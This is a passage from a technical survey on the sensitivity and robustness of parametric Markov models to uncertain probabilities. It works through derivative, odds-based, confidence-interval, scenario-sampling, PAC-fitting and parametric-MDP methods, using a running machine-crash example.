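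One example is a frog that hops between four rocks. From the first rock, it jumps to the four rocks with probabilities 3/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. If it starts on a random rock, the probability that it reaches the fourth rock without landing on the third is 0.5. The condition number is 0.3125, so the predicted change in this probability for a distance of 0.004 is at most 0.00125. Moving 0.002 of the first rock's jump probability from the third rock to the fourth produces exactly this change. Taking 0.001 from each of the first two rocks and adding 0.001 to each of the others has the same distance but no effect, because the frog's chance of success is 1/2 from either of the first two rocks and averages 1/2 over the other two.

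Their second example is a protocol with which a device picks a network address. The device sends up to four probes to find out whether the address is taken, and each probe goes unanswered with probability 0.25. If 20% of addresses are taken, the device avoids a collision with probability 0.999024. Raising every probe's probability of going unanswered by 0.003 lowers this figure by 0.000048, slightly more than the predicted 0.000047. Su and Rosenblum conclude that condition numbers predict the bounds "adequately, although not rigorously".

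The error in the linear prediction grows quickly as the loss probability moves away from 0.25. At 0.35, the linear prediction for a collision is 0.0025, while the model gives 0.0037. A collision requires four lost probes in a row, so its probability grows roughly with the fourth power of the loss probability.

Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains* (2014), distinguish such asymptotic bounds from non-asymptotic ones. A non-asymptotic bound is the exact range of the result for a given distance, and an asymptotic bound approximates that range with a simple formula, assuming the distance is small. They give algorithms and complexity results for both kinds under three measures of distance. *Asymptotic Perturbation Bounds for Probabilistic Model Checking with Empirically Determined Probability Parameters* (2016), by Su, Feng and colleagues,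 extends the asymptotic bounds to second order (the quadratic column in the table above). According to Badings and colleagues, the exact version of the problem is as hard as verifying a region if several states share parameters. The asymptotic bounds avoid this difficulty but guarantee nothing at a specific distance.

Perturbation theory for Markov chains is much older than its use in verification. Su and Rosenblum trace it to Schweitzer's work in the 1960s on the stationary distribution, the share of time that a chain spends in each state in the long run. Suppose a server fails with probability 0.001 per minute and recovers with probability 0.009 per minute. It is then down 10% of the time. If the failure probability is really 0.002, it is down 18% of the time, so an error of 0.001 in one transition probability shifts the result by 0.08. Chains that change state rarely are this sensitive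 because a small absolute error in a small probability is a large relative error.

Classical bounds of this kind do not directly apply to the machine's guarantee, because the machine always eventually finishes or crashes and the guarantee concerns how likely each ending is. They are more relevant to properties of long-run behaviour. *Verifying the long run behavior of probabilistic system models* uses perturbation analysis to compute upper and lower bounds on long-run probabilities for a given degree of uncertainty.

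### Measuring errors in odds

Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, looked for a measure of change under which a small error in a parameter of a Bayesian network can never have a large effect. In one of their examples, people are leaving a building but there is no smoke, and the network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone tampered with the alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this to 0.65, an increase of 0.15, which is about nine times the increase in the prior.

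They prove that the derivative of a result q with respect to a parameter p is never larger in size than

q(1−q) / (p(1−p)).

The result is therefore most fragile when the parameter is close to 0 or 1 but the result is not. For the machine, the bound is 0.121, which is exactly the derivative with respect to x.

A second theorem covers changes of any size. If the odds of the parameter change by some factor, the odds of the result rise or fall by at most the same factor. In the tampering example, both odds grow by a factor of about 1.85.

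Chan and Darwiche state the theorem for one parameter of a network without cycles. It also holds for a Markov chain with loops, as long as the parameter decides between two outcomes at a single state. If o is the odds of the parameter, the odds of the result have the form (Ao+B)/(Co+D), with no negative coefficients. Multiplying o by k multiplies the numerator and the denominator each by a factor between 1 and k, so their ratio changes by a factor of at most k.

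This gives a certified tolerance from only the nominal result and the limit. The machine's odds of crashing are 1 to 90, and the limit of 0.02 corresponds to odds of 1 to 49, so the odds can grow by a factor of 1.84. If the two parameters change one after the other, each change can multiply the odds of crashing by up to √1.84 = 1.355 without exceeding the limit. The guarantee must therefore hold as long as the odds of a fault and the odds of not recovering each rise by no more than 35%. The exact tolerance is 38%.

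The method gets weaker with more parameters because they must share the same margin for variation. For the ten-stage job described earlier, it allows each stage's odds of failure to rise by only 7%, although they could double before the guarantee fails. A parameter that occurs at several states also counts once for each state.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of parameters. The second machine from earlier faults half the time and recovers from 99% of its faults. Its derivatives are 0.039 for a fault and −0.98 for recovery, so recovery appears to matter 25 times as much. But a 1% relative increase in the fault probability raises the crash probability by 2%, while a 1% relative increase in the chance of not recovering raises it by only 1%. Measured by changes in odds, the two parameters matter almost equally. An engineer who ranks parameters by their derivatives assumes that all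 the estimates have about the same absolute error, which is implausible when the fault probability is 0.5 and the chance of not recovering is 0.01.

When no single parameter change can produce a desired result, changing several parameters together may. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) shows how to find all the joint changes that enforce a constraint, and which of them disturbs the overall distribution least.

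### Where another measurement helps most

Badings and colleagues address the more practical question of which parameter to choose if one can collect more data about only one. In their example, a vehicle has to collect a package and take it to a warehouse along a fixed route. Each of the five types of terrain has its own probability that the vehicle slips and fails to move. Estimating these probabilities from a limited number of trials on each terrain gives an expected duration of 25.51 steps, while the true probabilities give 21.62.

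| Terrain | Moves on the route | Trials | Estimated slipping probability | Derivative of the expected duration | Change in the upper bound per extra trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 0.50 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 0.42 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 60 | 0.53 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 3 | 22 | 0.41 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

The numbers of moves can be derived from their figures. A move on terrain with slipping probability v takes 1/(1−v) attempts on average, so the 13 moves together take an average of 25.51 attempts.

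Terrain 4 has the largest derivative, but an extra trial there would do little to lower the worst-case duration. The last column shows the reduction from one more trial on each terrain, calculated using a range for each slipping probability instead of a single estimate. The reduction for terrain 1 is about 40 times that for terrain 4.

The reversal has two causes. First, terrain 1 has only 12 trials, so its range is wide and shrinks quickly as data comes in. With the 90% confidence intervals that Badings and colleagues use, it extends to 0.85. Second, the derivative grows towards the upper end of the range. At a slipping probability of 0.85, the vehicle needs almost seven attempts per move, and the derivative for terrain 1 is about 186 instead of 16. For terrain 4, the range ends at 0.69, where the derivative is about 52. Terrain 1 therefore now has the larger derivative, even before accounting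 for the number of trials.

To compute the last column, Badings and colleagues introduce parametric robust Markov chains, whose transition probabilities may lie anywhere within limits that are functions of parameters. In the example, the parameters are the numbers of trials. For each choice of parameters, the result is the worst case over all probabilities within the limits.

Differentiating a worst case is harder than differentiating an ordinary result because the worst case comes from an optimisation at every state. Badings and colleagues combine these optimisations into one linear program. Its solution shows which limits are active, meaning that the worst case lies exactly on them. They keep only the active limits, treat them as equations, and differentiate the equations as they would for an ordinary chain.

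For example, the state from the discussion of interval chains has three successors, with crash probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. In the worst case, it moves to them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The active limits are the upper limit of 0.5 for the first successor and the lower limit of 0.1 for the third, and the second gets the remaining probability. Raising the first limit by a small amount δ moves δ from the second successor to the first, which adds 0.2δ to the crash probability. Small changes to the second successor's limits, 0.2 and 0.6, have no effect.

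The derivative does not always exist. If the upper limit for the second successor were 0.4 instead of 0.6, it would be active too. Lowering it slightly would reduce the worst-case crash probability, but raising it would change nothing, so the worst-case probability has a kink there. A similar problem can arise if two successors are equally bad, because more than one choice of transition probabilities then gives the worst case. The method works if the number of active limits at each state is one less than the number of successors and the resulting equations have a unique solution.

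### Models with thousands of parameters

Solving one system per parameter is slow when there are many parameters, so Badings and colleagues also developed a way to find only the k largest derivatives. They give each parameter a weight between 0 and 1, require the weights to add up to k, and use a linear program to find the weights that maximise the weighted sum of the derivatives. They don't have to compute the individual derivatives, because the equations for the weighted sum are as simple as those for a single derivative. The maximum is always attained with k weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the parameters with weight 1 are the ones with the k largest derivatives.

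"Largest" takes the sign into account here. In the machine, the program would pick x for k = 1 even if the derivative for y were −5. Finding the parameters with the strongest effect in either direction therefore takes two runs, one for the largest derivatives and one for the smallest.

The table shows results for enlarged versions of the terrain example, on a computer with a 4 GHz Intel Core i9 processor and 64 GB of memory. The times for all derivatives are extrapolated from ten parameters.

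| Type of chain | States | Parameters | Computing the result | All derivatives | Largest derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 5,000 | 921 | 1.9 s | 20 s | 4.5 s |
| ordinary | 80,000 | 9,831 | 26 s | 5,650 s | 348 s |
| ordinary | 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 903 s | 37,078 s | 1,550 s |
| robust | 5,000 | 921 | 30 s | 25 s | 0.9 s |
| robust | 20,000 | 1,000 | 340 s | 160 s | 3.5 s |

For robust chains, computing the worst case takes most of the time, and it reached the one-hour limit at 80,000 states. Once the worst case is known, finding the largest derivative takes almost no extra time. For ordinary chains, the alternative is one solve per parameter. The method based on visit counts would need only one additional solve for all the derivatives, so it should be competitive even when only a few are needed.

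Badings and colleagues also tested whether derivatives are a good guide to which parameter to sample next. They started with 100 samples for every parameter, then repeatedly chose one parameter to sample further. In a grid with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters, choosing the parameter with the best derivative brought the worst-case bound close to the true value faster than sampling evenly or always choosing the widest range. It also did better than choosing by the width of each range weighted by the expected number of visits.

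For models too large to store, one can estimate derivatives from simulated runs. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) does this with a technique adapted from reinforcement learning. The method keeps a score for each parameter during each run. When a transition with probability p occurs, it takes the derivative of p with respect to that parameter, divides it by p, and adds the result to the score. The estimate is the average, over many runs, of the final score multiplied by the run's result.

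In the machine, each fault adds 1/x = 10 to the score for x. Only runs that end in a crash count, since the others have a result of 0. A run that crashes on its first fault has a score of 10 and probability 0.01. One that crashes on its second has a score of 20 and probability 0.0009, and so on. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the products gives 0.121, the same as before.

Gall and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate has no systematic error if runs are certain to end and some regularity conditions hold. On synthetic chains with 100 parameters and about 260,000 states, a standard exact solver took more than 200 seconds, while their method's running time depended mainly on how long the runs were. With a million runs, the estimated gradient differed from the exact one by 1.3% of its length. The method also works for models with continuous states, which the exact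 solvers cannot handle.

Their goal is to find good parameter values by gradient descent, for which rough estimates are often enough. Analysing a safety guarantee this way is harder, because crashes are rare and most runs contribute nothing to the estimate. For the machine, estimating the derivative for x with a standard error of 10% takes about 10,000 runs. If crashes were a thousand times rarer, it would take millions.

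### When the derivative points to the wrong parameter

"Sensitivity analysis" can also refer to worst-case methods. In *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time*, De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) let each transition distribution vary over a set and compute the highest and lowest expected values by working backwards from the last step. This gives the range of the result instead of the ranking of parameters that derivatives give.

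Derivatives and perturbation bounds can disagree about which assumption a guarantee depends on. For example, the chain that reaches its target with probability p(1−p)q does so with probability 0.1625 at the nominal values p = 0.5 and q = 0.65. Suppose the guarantee requires at least 0.14. The derivative at the nominal values is 0.25 with respect to q and 0 with respect to p. If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and q anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7, however, an error in p alone could lower the probability to 0.1365 and break the guarantee, while an error in q alone could lower it only to 0.15. The second derivative with respect to p would reveal the problem here, because the probability curves downwards on both sides of p = 0.5.

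Parameters can also be ranked by their effect on the worst case, using one region check per parameter. Each check fixes one parameter at its nominal value and lets the others vary over their ranges. The more the worst case improves, the more the guarantee depends on that parameter. For the machine and the box of radius 0.03, the worst case is 0.0191 with no parameter fixed. Fixing x, the fault probability, lowers it to 0.0142, and fixing y lowers it to 0.0147, so x matters slightly more, as the derivatives also suggest.

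With a thousand parameters this is usually too slow, and one has to use derivatives to decide which parameters to examine more closely. A single region check can then test whether the ranking missed anything important. It fixes the high-ranked parameters at pessimistic values and lets the low-ranked ones vary over their full ranges. In the chain for p(1−p)q, with q fixed at 0.6, the result would drop from 0.15 to 0.126 as p varies, which shows that p should not have been dismissed.

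## Where the ranges come from: data and distributions over parameters

The machine's guarantee still holds if both of its probabilities are off by up to 0.033. Whether that margin is enough depends on how accurately those probabilities are known. Data can provide an interval for each parameter, and a region check can then test the guarantee over the whole box that the intervals form. If the parameters vary from day to day or between machines, one can describe them with a probability distribution and ask how often the guarantee holds.

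### Confidence intervals for transition probabilities

Each time the machine is at work, it either develops a fault or finishes, so each visit to the work state is one trial of x. The observed share of faults estimates x, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the estimate. In n independent trials, the chance that the observed share is off by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). To keep this chance below α, one needs

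n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2t²).

The guarantee depends on both intervals being right. If each is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. Dividing the permitted error this way is called a Bonferroni correction. With α = 0.025 and t = 0.033, the formula gives 2,012 trials for each parameter.

Trials of y are harder to get, because the machine can attempt recovery only after a fault. It enters the fault state 0.11 times per job on average, so 2,012 trials take about 18,300 jobs, about 200 of which end in a crash. An engineer could instead provoke faults on a test bench, if provoked faults are as easy to recover from as natural ones.

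With that many jobs on record, one could estimate the crash probability directly by counting crashes. If 8 of 730 jobs crash, a standard calculation puts the probability below 0.02 with 95% confidence. For a machine this simple, estimating the parameters is unnecessary. It is useful when crashes of the whole system are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, or when someone has already tested the parts separately.

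Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary here because its bound must also cover probabilities near 0.5, where observed shares fluctuate most. Clopper-Pearson intervals use the exact binomial distribution and are much narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1. One-sided limits are also enough, since only a high x or a low y can break the guarantee. With both changes, a little over 400 trials of each parameter suffice, provided that the observed shares match the nominal values.

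The difference is larger for small probabilities. In the ten-stage job described earlier, each stage fails with probability 0.001, and the guarantee holds if every stage's failure probability is at most 0.0020. Establishing this bound for all ten stages with 95% joint confidence takes about 12,000 trials per stage using exact one-sided limits and about 2.6 million using Hoeffding's inequality.

Dividing the permitted error among a thousand parameters instead of two multiplies Hoeffding's number of trials by only 2.4 if the intervals keep the same width. The larger increase comes from narrowing the intervals, which is usually necessary because the joint tolerance shrinks as parameters are added. Halving the width takes four times as many trials. A parameter that occurs at several states is easier to estimate, since trials from all of those states count towards the same interval.

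### Carrying the intervals through to the result

The intervals don't have to fit inside the square of radius 0.033. Suppose a log records 1,000 visits to the work state with 100 faults, and the machine recovered from 90 of them. The first row below uses only this log, and the second adds 300 bench tests with 270 recoveries. Each limit on a parameter holds with 97.5% confidence, so each limit on the crash probability holds with 95% confidence.

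| Data on recovery | x at most | y at least | Crash probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.120 | 0.824 | 0.0235 |
| 360 of 400 | 0.120 | 0.866 | 0.0180 |

Although the estimates equal the nominal values, the log establishes the guarantee only when combined with the bench tests. The lower limit for y is then still slightly outside the square tolerance, but the narrower interval for x compensates.

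FACT, a tool by Radu Calinescu and colleagues, automates this kind of calculation. It computes joint confidence intervals for the parameters from the observed transition counts, then uses the solution function to turn them into a confidence interval for the property. For the machine, evaluating the formula at the worst corner of the parameter ranges gives the upper end of this interval. If the function is too large to compute, parameter lifting can bound the result instead.

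The 95% means that if the whole data collection were repeated many times, the calculated limit would be at or above the true crash probability in at least 95% of the repetitions. The crash probability of at most 0.0180 is separate from the 5% risk that this bound is wrong. The calculation assumes that trials are independent and that the machine will continue to behave as it did while the log was kept.

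One can also put the confidence intervals directly on the transitions, as in an interval Markov chain. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes several such methods for MDPs, which work at a given confidence level. As with parameter lifting, the bound can be loose if states share parameters.

### Drawing the parameters at random

Some parameters vary too much for one interval to be useful. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) consider a drone carrying a payload through a valley, where wind pushes it off course with probabilities that depend on the weather. The drone may be able to fly in most weather but not in a rare storm, so no guarantee can cover all weather. It may be enough that the drone can meet its specification on 90% of days.

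This approach treats the parameters as random variables. The satisfaction probability is the chance that parameter values drawn from their distribution give a model that satisfies the property. In the drone example, the draws come from historical weather records. The method needs only independent draws from the distribution, not a formula for it.

For the machine, suppose x is uniform between 0.05 and 0.2 and y is uniform between 0.8 and 0.95. The satisfaction probability is then the safe share of the area, which is the 65% found earlier. In a large model nobody can compute this share exactly, but sampling parameter values and running an ordinary model checker on each resulting model gives an estimate.

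If more than a fraction e of the distribution violated the property, each draw would pass with probability below 1−e, and all N draws would pass with probability below (1−e)^N. So if all N draws pass and (1−e)^N is at most b, we can conclude with confidence 1−b that at most a fraction e of the distribution violates the property. For e = 0.01 and b = 0.001, this takes 688 draws.

The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of states or parameters, because each draw only passes or fails. The same 688 draws are enough for the machine and for the drone model of Badings and colleagues, which has 900 parameters. Larger models only make each check slower. Parameter lifting, by contrast, can run out of memory with four parameters.

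The argument is a simple case of the scenario approach, a method for optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints. The method samples finitely many constraints, solves the problem for those, and bounds the probability that the solution violates a constraint outside the sample. Here each possible instantiation gives one constraint, that its crash probability must not exceed the limit.

### When some draws fail

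A failed draw is a real violation, so it shows that the region is not entirely safe. Badings and colleagues can still use the results of all the draws, including failures, to compute a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, for example "at least 80%, with confidence 90%". Applying the method to the negated property gives an upper bound. In their experiments, several thousand draws gave tight bounds with high confidence. Correcting an error in their earlier conference paper made one of the bounds slightly more conservative.

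In the exact binomial calculation, each failure raises e. With 688 draws and b = 0.001, e is 0.010 with no failures, 0.0134 with one and 0.0163 with two. For the machine with the uniform distribution above, 1,000 draws would produce about 354 failures, and one could then claim with 95% confidence that the satisfaction probability is at least 62%.

The number of draws has to be fixed in advance. Allowing for one failure at e = 0.01 and b = 0.001 takes 920 draws. Someone who plans 688, sees one failure and then adds 232 more has had two chances to pass, so the risk of a false claim may be as high as 0.002.

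### Fitting a polynomial to the draws

Passing or failing is little information to extract from a model checker that has computed a probability. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, use the computed values to fit a polynomial that stands in for the solution function. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their method has three steps:

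1. Choose the degree of the polynomial and draw enough parameter values at random.
2. Compute the exact result at each draw with a model checker.
3. Find the coefficients for which the largest error at any draw is as small as possible. This is a linear program, and its optimal value is the margin λ.

With confidence 1−η, the polynomial is then within λ of the true result everywhere except on a fraction ε of the distribution. For n parameters and degree d, the number of draws must be at least

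(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + C + 1),

where C is the number of coefficients, (n+d)!/(n!·d!).

One example is a cloud service that admits a request with probability p and repairs it with probability q, with some failed repairs starting over. The chance of success is pq/(1−p²+p²q). For p between 0.2 and 0.9, q between 0.2 and 0.8, and ε = η = 0.05, a linear fit takes 280 draws and has a margin of 0.090, while a quadratic fit takes 400 draws and has a margin of 0.034. Repeating both with new draws gave different coefficients and margins of 0.098 and 0.038, so each fit has its own guarantee.

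The number of draws now grows with the number of parameters, because each additional coefficient requires more draws. A quadratic fit needs 2,800 draws with ten parameters and about 206,000 with a hundred.

A fitted polynomial is easy to plot or integrate, but it gives only a loose upper limit, because one has to add the margin to its highest value. In the example, the linear fit plus its margin reaches 0.933, while the true maximum is 0.859. Fitting only a constant, which amounts to taking the highest value among the draws, comes closer here. With 200 draws, Chi and colleagues found a highest value of about 0.856 and concluded that the success probability stays below 0.9 in the sense of the statistical guarantee.

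The same draws would have supported a limit of 0.857, which the corner p = 0.9, q = 0.8 violates. The certificate would still be correct, because it allows violations on up to 5% of the distribution and the violating points make up far less than that. However, it would not guarantee the limit for the whole box.

When a model is too large to check at each draw, the method can estimate the results by simulation. The margins of the two estimates then add up, as do their error rates. In the cloud example, simulation raised the margin of a quadratic fit from 0.040 to 0.076. The number of simulations follows the same formula as Hoeffding's inequality. Small crash probabilities require many runs, since an accuracy of 0.001 with an error rate of 1% takes about 2.6 million at every draw.

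### Searching with DIRECT

Random draws search inefficiently for the worst case because they don't concentrate where the results are bad. Chi and colleagues therefore added DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"), an optimisation algorithm that needs no derivatives. It evaluates the centre of the box, cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides and evaluates the new centres. It then divides the pieces that either have a bad value at the centre or are large enough to contain one elsewhere.

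For the machine, with x from 0.05 to 0.2 and y from 0.8 to 0.95, the crash probability at the centre of the region is 0.0175, which is within the limit. The first cut produces a smaller region centred at x = 0.175, y = 0.875, where the crash probability is 0.0258, which exceeds the limit.

DIRECT can also support a proof. If the result never changes by more than L per unit of distance, the worst value in a piece exceeds the value at its centre by at most L times the distance from the centre to a corner. Applying this bound to every piece covers the whole box, but L must be proven. The steepest slope between sampled points is not a safe substitute because it is usually too low.

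When the transition probabilities are linear in the parameters, Chi and colleagues calculate L as the number of states times the largest coefficient. This formula fails for chains with loops. For example, suppose a component succeeds with probability x at each step, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise tries again. Its chance of eventual success is x/(x+0.01), which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as x goes from 0.01 to 0.02. The average slope is about 17, but the formula gives 3. Someone who used this formula in a proof could therefore accept an unsafe box.

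The experiments covered 2,997 benchmark problems, with limits of 10 minutes and 15 GB of memory on a desktop computer. Random sampling with a fitted constant finished on 1,979 of them, the standard version of DIRECT on 1,380, and its most successful variant on 1,516. Most of the runs that the best DIRECT variants completed took less than 10 seconds.

Standard DIRECT and random sampling both produced a usable result on 1,339 problems. DIRECT found a more extreme value on 1,127 of these and sampling on 59, with 153 ties, so random sampling usually stops short of the worst case. The shortfall was mostly small, with a mean difference of 0.0046 for probabilities. In 86.5% of cases the two values differed by no more than the margin λ, but this is a loose test, because the best-fitting constant has a margin of half the spread between the highest and lowest sampled values. The experiments did not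 compute the true optimum, so they do not show how far either method was from it.

### Several requirements at once

Engineers usually have more than one requirement, and the same parameter values may violate several. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, ask how many random tests it takes to expose all the requirements that can fail. If a random draw of parameter values violates requirement j with probability a_j, the probability that k draws all miss the violation is (1−a_j)^k. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of requirements whose violations remain undiscovered.

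One of the models, the file transfer protocol brp, has two requirements, which random draws violate with probabilities of at least 0.257 and 0.307. After ten draws, the expected number of requirements with no violation found is at most 0.743¹⁰ + 0.693¹⁰, or 0.077. The sum is valid even if the two sets of violations overlap.

To save time, the method first fits a quadratic polynomial for each requirement and calls the model checker only on candidates, the draws where the polynomial plus its margin indicates a possible violation. The experiments count only violations that the model checker confirms, because many candidates can be false alarms. For one requirement of a consensus protocol, 40% of the draws were true violations and another 43% were false alarms. At those rates, five draws are needed for at least a 90% chance of hitting a true violation, but two are enough to hit a candidate.

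The PAC guarantee does not apply to the polynomials in these experiments. The linear program tended to overfit, so Chi and colleagues used a modified version that keeps the coefficients small, and they state that the guarantee does not extend to their numerical solution of it. Instead, they tested the finished polynomials on 256 new parameter values for each model, checking every requirement exactly. For 27 of the 28 requirements, the polynomial missed no violation, which limits the share of draws with a missed violation to 3.1%. For the other requirement it missed one, which raises the limit to 4.1%.

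These limits hold simultaneously for all 28 requirements with 97.5% confidence. The experiment needed 84 confidence limits, three per requirement, so each had to have at most a 0.0003 probability of being wrong. A single limit at 97.5% confidence would have been 1.4% instead of 3.1%.

The complete procedure took 0.8 to 107 seconds for the ten main models, the largest of which has 78,332 states. In a separate experiment with a 30-minute limit, it handled versions of two models with more than 3.3 million states. Reducing the expected number of undiscovered requirements to 0.1 took 9 to 13 tests.

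These numbers are small because violations were common. Each requirement failed on roughly 34% to 45% of the draws, which came from a uniform distribution. If only 0.1% of the distribution violated a requirement, finding a violation with 90% probability would take about 2,300 tests. The method is therefore better suited to finding weaknesses in an early design than to checking a guarantee that probably holds.

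DiPS, an older tool for Markov chains, also handles several requirements but starts from observed data. According to Chi and colleagues, it divides the parameter space into boxes and classifies each one using confidence intervals calculated from that data.

### The worst case or most cases

A region check and a scenario certificate can use the same model and the same box but support different claims:

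| | Worst case over a region | Most of a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a range for each parameter | independent draws of all parameters |
| Claim | the property holds at every point | the property fails on at most a fraction e |
| Risk of a false claim | none beyond the risk that the true values lie outside the region | b, if the draws come from the right distribution |
| Main cost | many boxes when parameters are shared | more draws for a smaller e |
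| Effect of one violation | the region is not accepting | e rises slightly |

The worst case is the natural choice when a parameter has a single unknown value, such as the fault probability of one particular machine. If that machine violates the limit, it makes no difference that most other values in the range would have been safe. A worst-case claim also needs no assumption about which values in the range are likely, so it holds even if an adversary picks them.

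The distribution is the better choice when the parameters actually vary and occasional failures are acceptable. A box contains combinations of values that may never occur, such as calm air in one part of the drone's valley and a storm in the next. Draws from weather records leave out such combinations. With hundreds of parameters, sampling may also be the only method that finishes.

The certificate holds only for the distribution that supplied the draws. Suppose the machine's fault probability is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.15 on 2% of days, and its recovery probability is normally 0.9 but falls to 0.83 on 2% of days. Either change alone leaves the crash probability below 0.019, but together they raise it to 0.029. An engineer who treats the changes as independent will draw both at once with probability 0.0004, so 688 draws will all pass about three times in four. But if hot weather causes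 both changes, they always coincide, and the guarantee fails on 2% of days, twice the 1% that the certificate allows. Drawing more samples from the same wrong distribution would not reveal the error. A region check over fault probabilities from 0.1 to 0.15 and recovery probabilities from 0.83 to 0.9 would find the failure at 0.15 and 0.83.

Smaller errors in the distribution weaken the guarantee less. If the true distribution gives every set of parameter values at most c times the probability that the assumed one does, a certified bound of e on the failing fraction rises to at most c·e. In the hot-weather example, c is 50, so a certified bound of 1% would allow failures on up to half of all days.

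A uniform distribution is also an assumption that affects the result. With x and 1−y both between 0.05 and 0.2, the machine is safe with probability 65% if both are uniform, and 82% if their logarithms are uniform, which makes 0.05 to 0.1 as likely as 0.1 to 0.2. Chi and colleagues use the uniform distribution by default and point out that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen distribution. They also warn against applying the PAC guarantee to the worst point in the box. The polynomial is probably accurate at a randomly chosen point, but it may be inaccurate at the worst one.

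The two methods can be combined when the distribution is known well enough. If a region check proves that the property holds throughout a box containing 99% of the distribution, the property fails on at most 1% of it, and this bound has no sampling error.

A correct certificate that the crash probability is below 2% on 99% of days does not limit the crash probability on the remaining days, so the overall probability can still exceed 2%. If the machine crashed on every job on those days, the average over all days could be as high as 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01, or about 3%. To keep the average close to the limit, e, the fraction of days not covered, has to be much smaller than the limit, and the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/e.

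## Models in which an agent or its environment makes choices

The machine so far involves no decisions, so once x and y have values, its behavior depends only on chance. If an operator or an opponent can choose actions, the model becomes a parametric Markov decision process (pMDP). A bound on its crash probability then depends on who makes the choices and what they know about the parameters.

### Whose choices they are

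Suppose the machine faults with probability 0.1, and the operator can respond with a quick restart or a full repair. The restart recovers the machine with probability y, between 0.85 and 0.95, and the repair with probability z, between 0.93 and 0.97. If the operator always follows a procedure that requires the repair, the crash probability is at most 0.0077. If the choice depends on who is on shift, or if an attacker can block the repair, the bound must also cover the restart and rises to 0.0164.

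The first bound is angelic and the second demonic. Treating an opponent's choices as the agent's can produce a false guarantee, whereas the reverse only makes a bound too pessimistic.

A model with both an agent and an opponent is a stochastic game, in which two players choose actions at different states and chance determines the next state. Junges and colleagues define a parametric version of these games, but their verification methods cover only pMCs and pMDPs, where at most one side makes choices.

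### The game that lifting produces

For a chain, parameter lifting turns the choice between each parameter's lowest and highest value into an action. A pMDP already has actions, so Quatmann and colleagues assign the two kinds of choice to different players. At each state, the first player picks one of the original actions, which leads to an intermediate state where the second player picks an extreme value for each parameter in that action. The result is a stochastic game, even though the original model had only one decision-maker.

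Either player can aim for a high or a low crash probability, which gives four values for the restart-or-repair example:

| Operator's choice | Parameter values | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| worst (restart) | worst | 0.0164 |
| best (repair) | worst | 0.0077 |
| worst (restart) | best | 0.0055 |
| best (repair) | best | 0.0033 |

Each value can prove something different about a limit:

- If the first value is within the limit, every policy is safe at every instantiation. This is the case for a limit of 0.02.
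- If the second is within the limit, at least one policy is safe throughout the region. For a limit of 0.01, always repairing is such a policy.
- If the third exceeds the limit, some policy breaks it at every instantiation. For a limit of 0.005, always restarting does so.
- If the fourth exceeds the limit, no policy is safe anywhere in the region. This is the case for a limit of 0.003.

If none of these tests gives an answer, the region has to be split, as with chains. The first and last values can be computed without solving a game, because both players have the same objective and a model checker can treat them as one player. The middle two require solving a stochastic game, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known, although value iteration often works well.

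In tests by Quatmann and colleagues, with a one-hour limit and a coverage target of 95%, a semi-autonomous vehicle model with 1.3 million states and two parameters took 37 boxes and 1,612 seconds. A version with four parameters and only 379 states took 621,175 boxes and more than 900 seconds. The number of parameters therefore matters as much for pMDPs as for chains. Each check can also take longer for a pMDP. The largest file transfer protocol model took 13 boxes in both forms, but 233 seconds as a chain and 3,424 seconds as a pMDP, which had about twice as many states.

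### One policy for all values or one for each

Now suppose the same unknown condition affects the operator's two actions in opposite ways. Action A recovers with probability y and action B with probability 1.8−y, where y lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The fault probability is still 0.1.

An operator who knows y can pick the better action, which recovers with probability at least 0.9. The crash probability is then highest at y = 0.9, where both actions are equally good and it equals 0.0110. If an operator doesn't know y and always uses A, the highest crash probability is 0.0164, at y = 0.85. Always using B has the same maximum, at y = 0.95.

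Tossing a fair coin between the actions at each fault gives a recovery probability of ½y + ½(1.8−y) = 0.9. The parameter cancels out, so the crash probability is 0.0110 for every y. Whether a limit of 0.015 holds therefore depends on what the policy may know and whether it may randomise:

| Policy | Worst crash probability | At most 0.015? |
|---|---|---|
| chosen with knowledge of y | 0.0110 | yes |
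| the same action at every fault | 0.0164 | no |
| deterministic, may depend on earlier faults | 0.0155 | no |
| fair coin at every fault | 0.0110 | yes |
| any policy whatsoever | 0.0164 | no |

The third row shows that remembering earlier faults isn't enough, because a deterministic policy must still choose one action at the first fault. If that action has a recovery probability of 0.85, the probability of crashing at the first fault is already 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, and later faults add to it.

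The first two rows differ in the order of their quantifiers. With σ for a policy and v for an instantiation in the region R, they correspond to

- for all v in R there is a σ such that the property holds, and
- there is a σ such that for all v in R the property holds.

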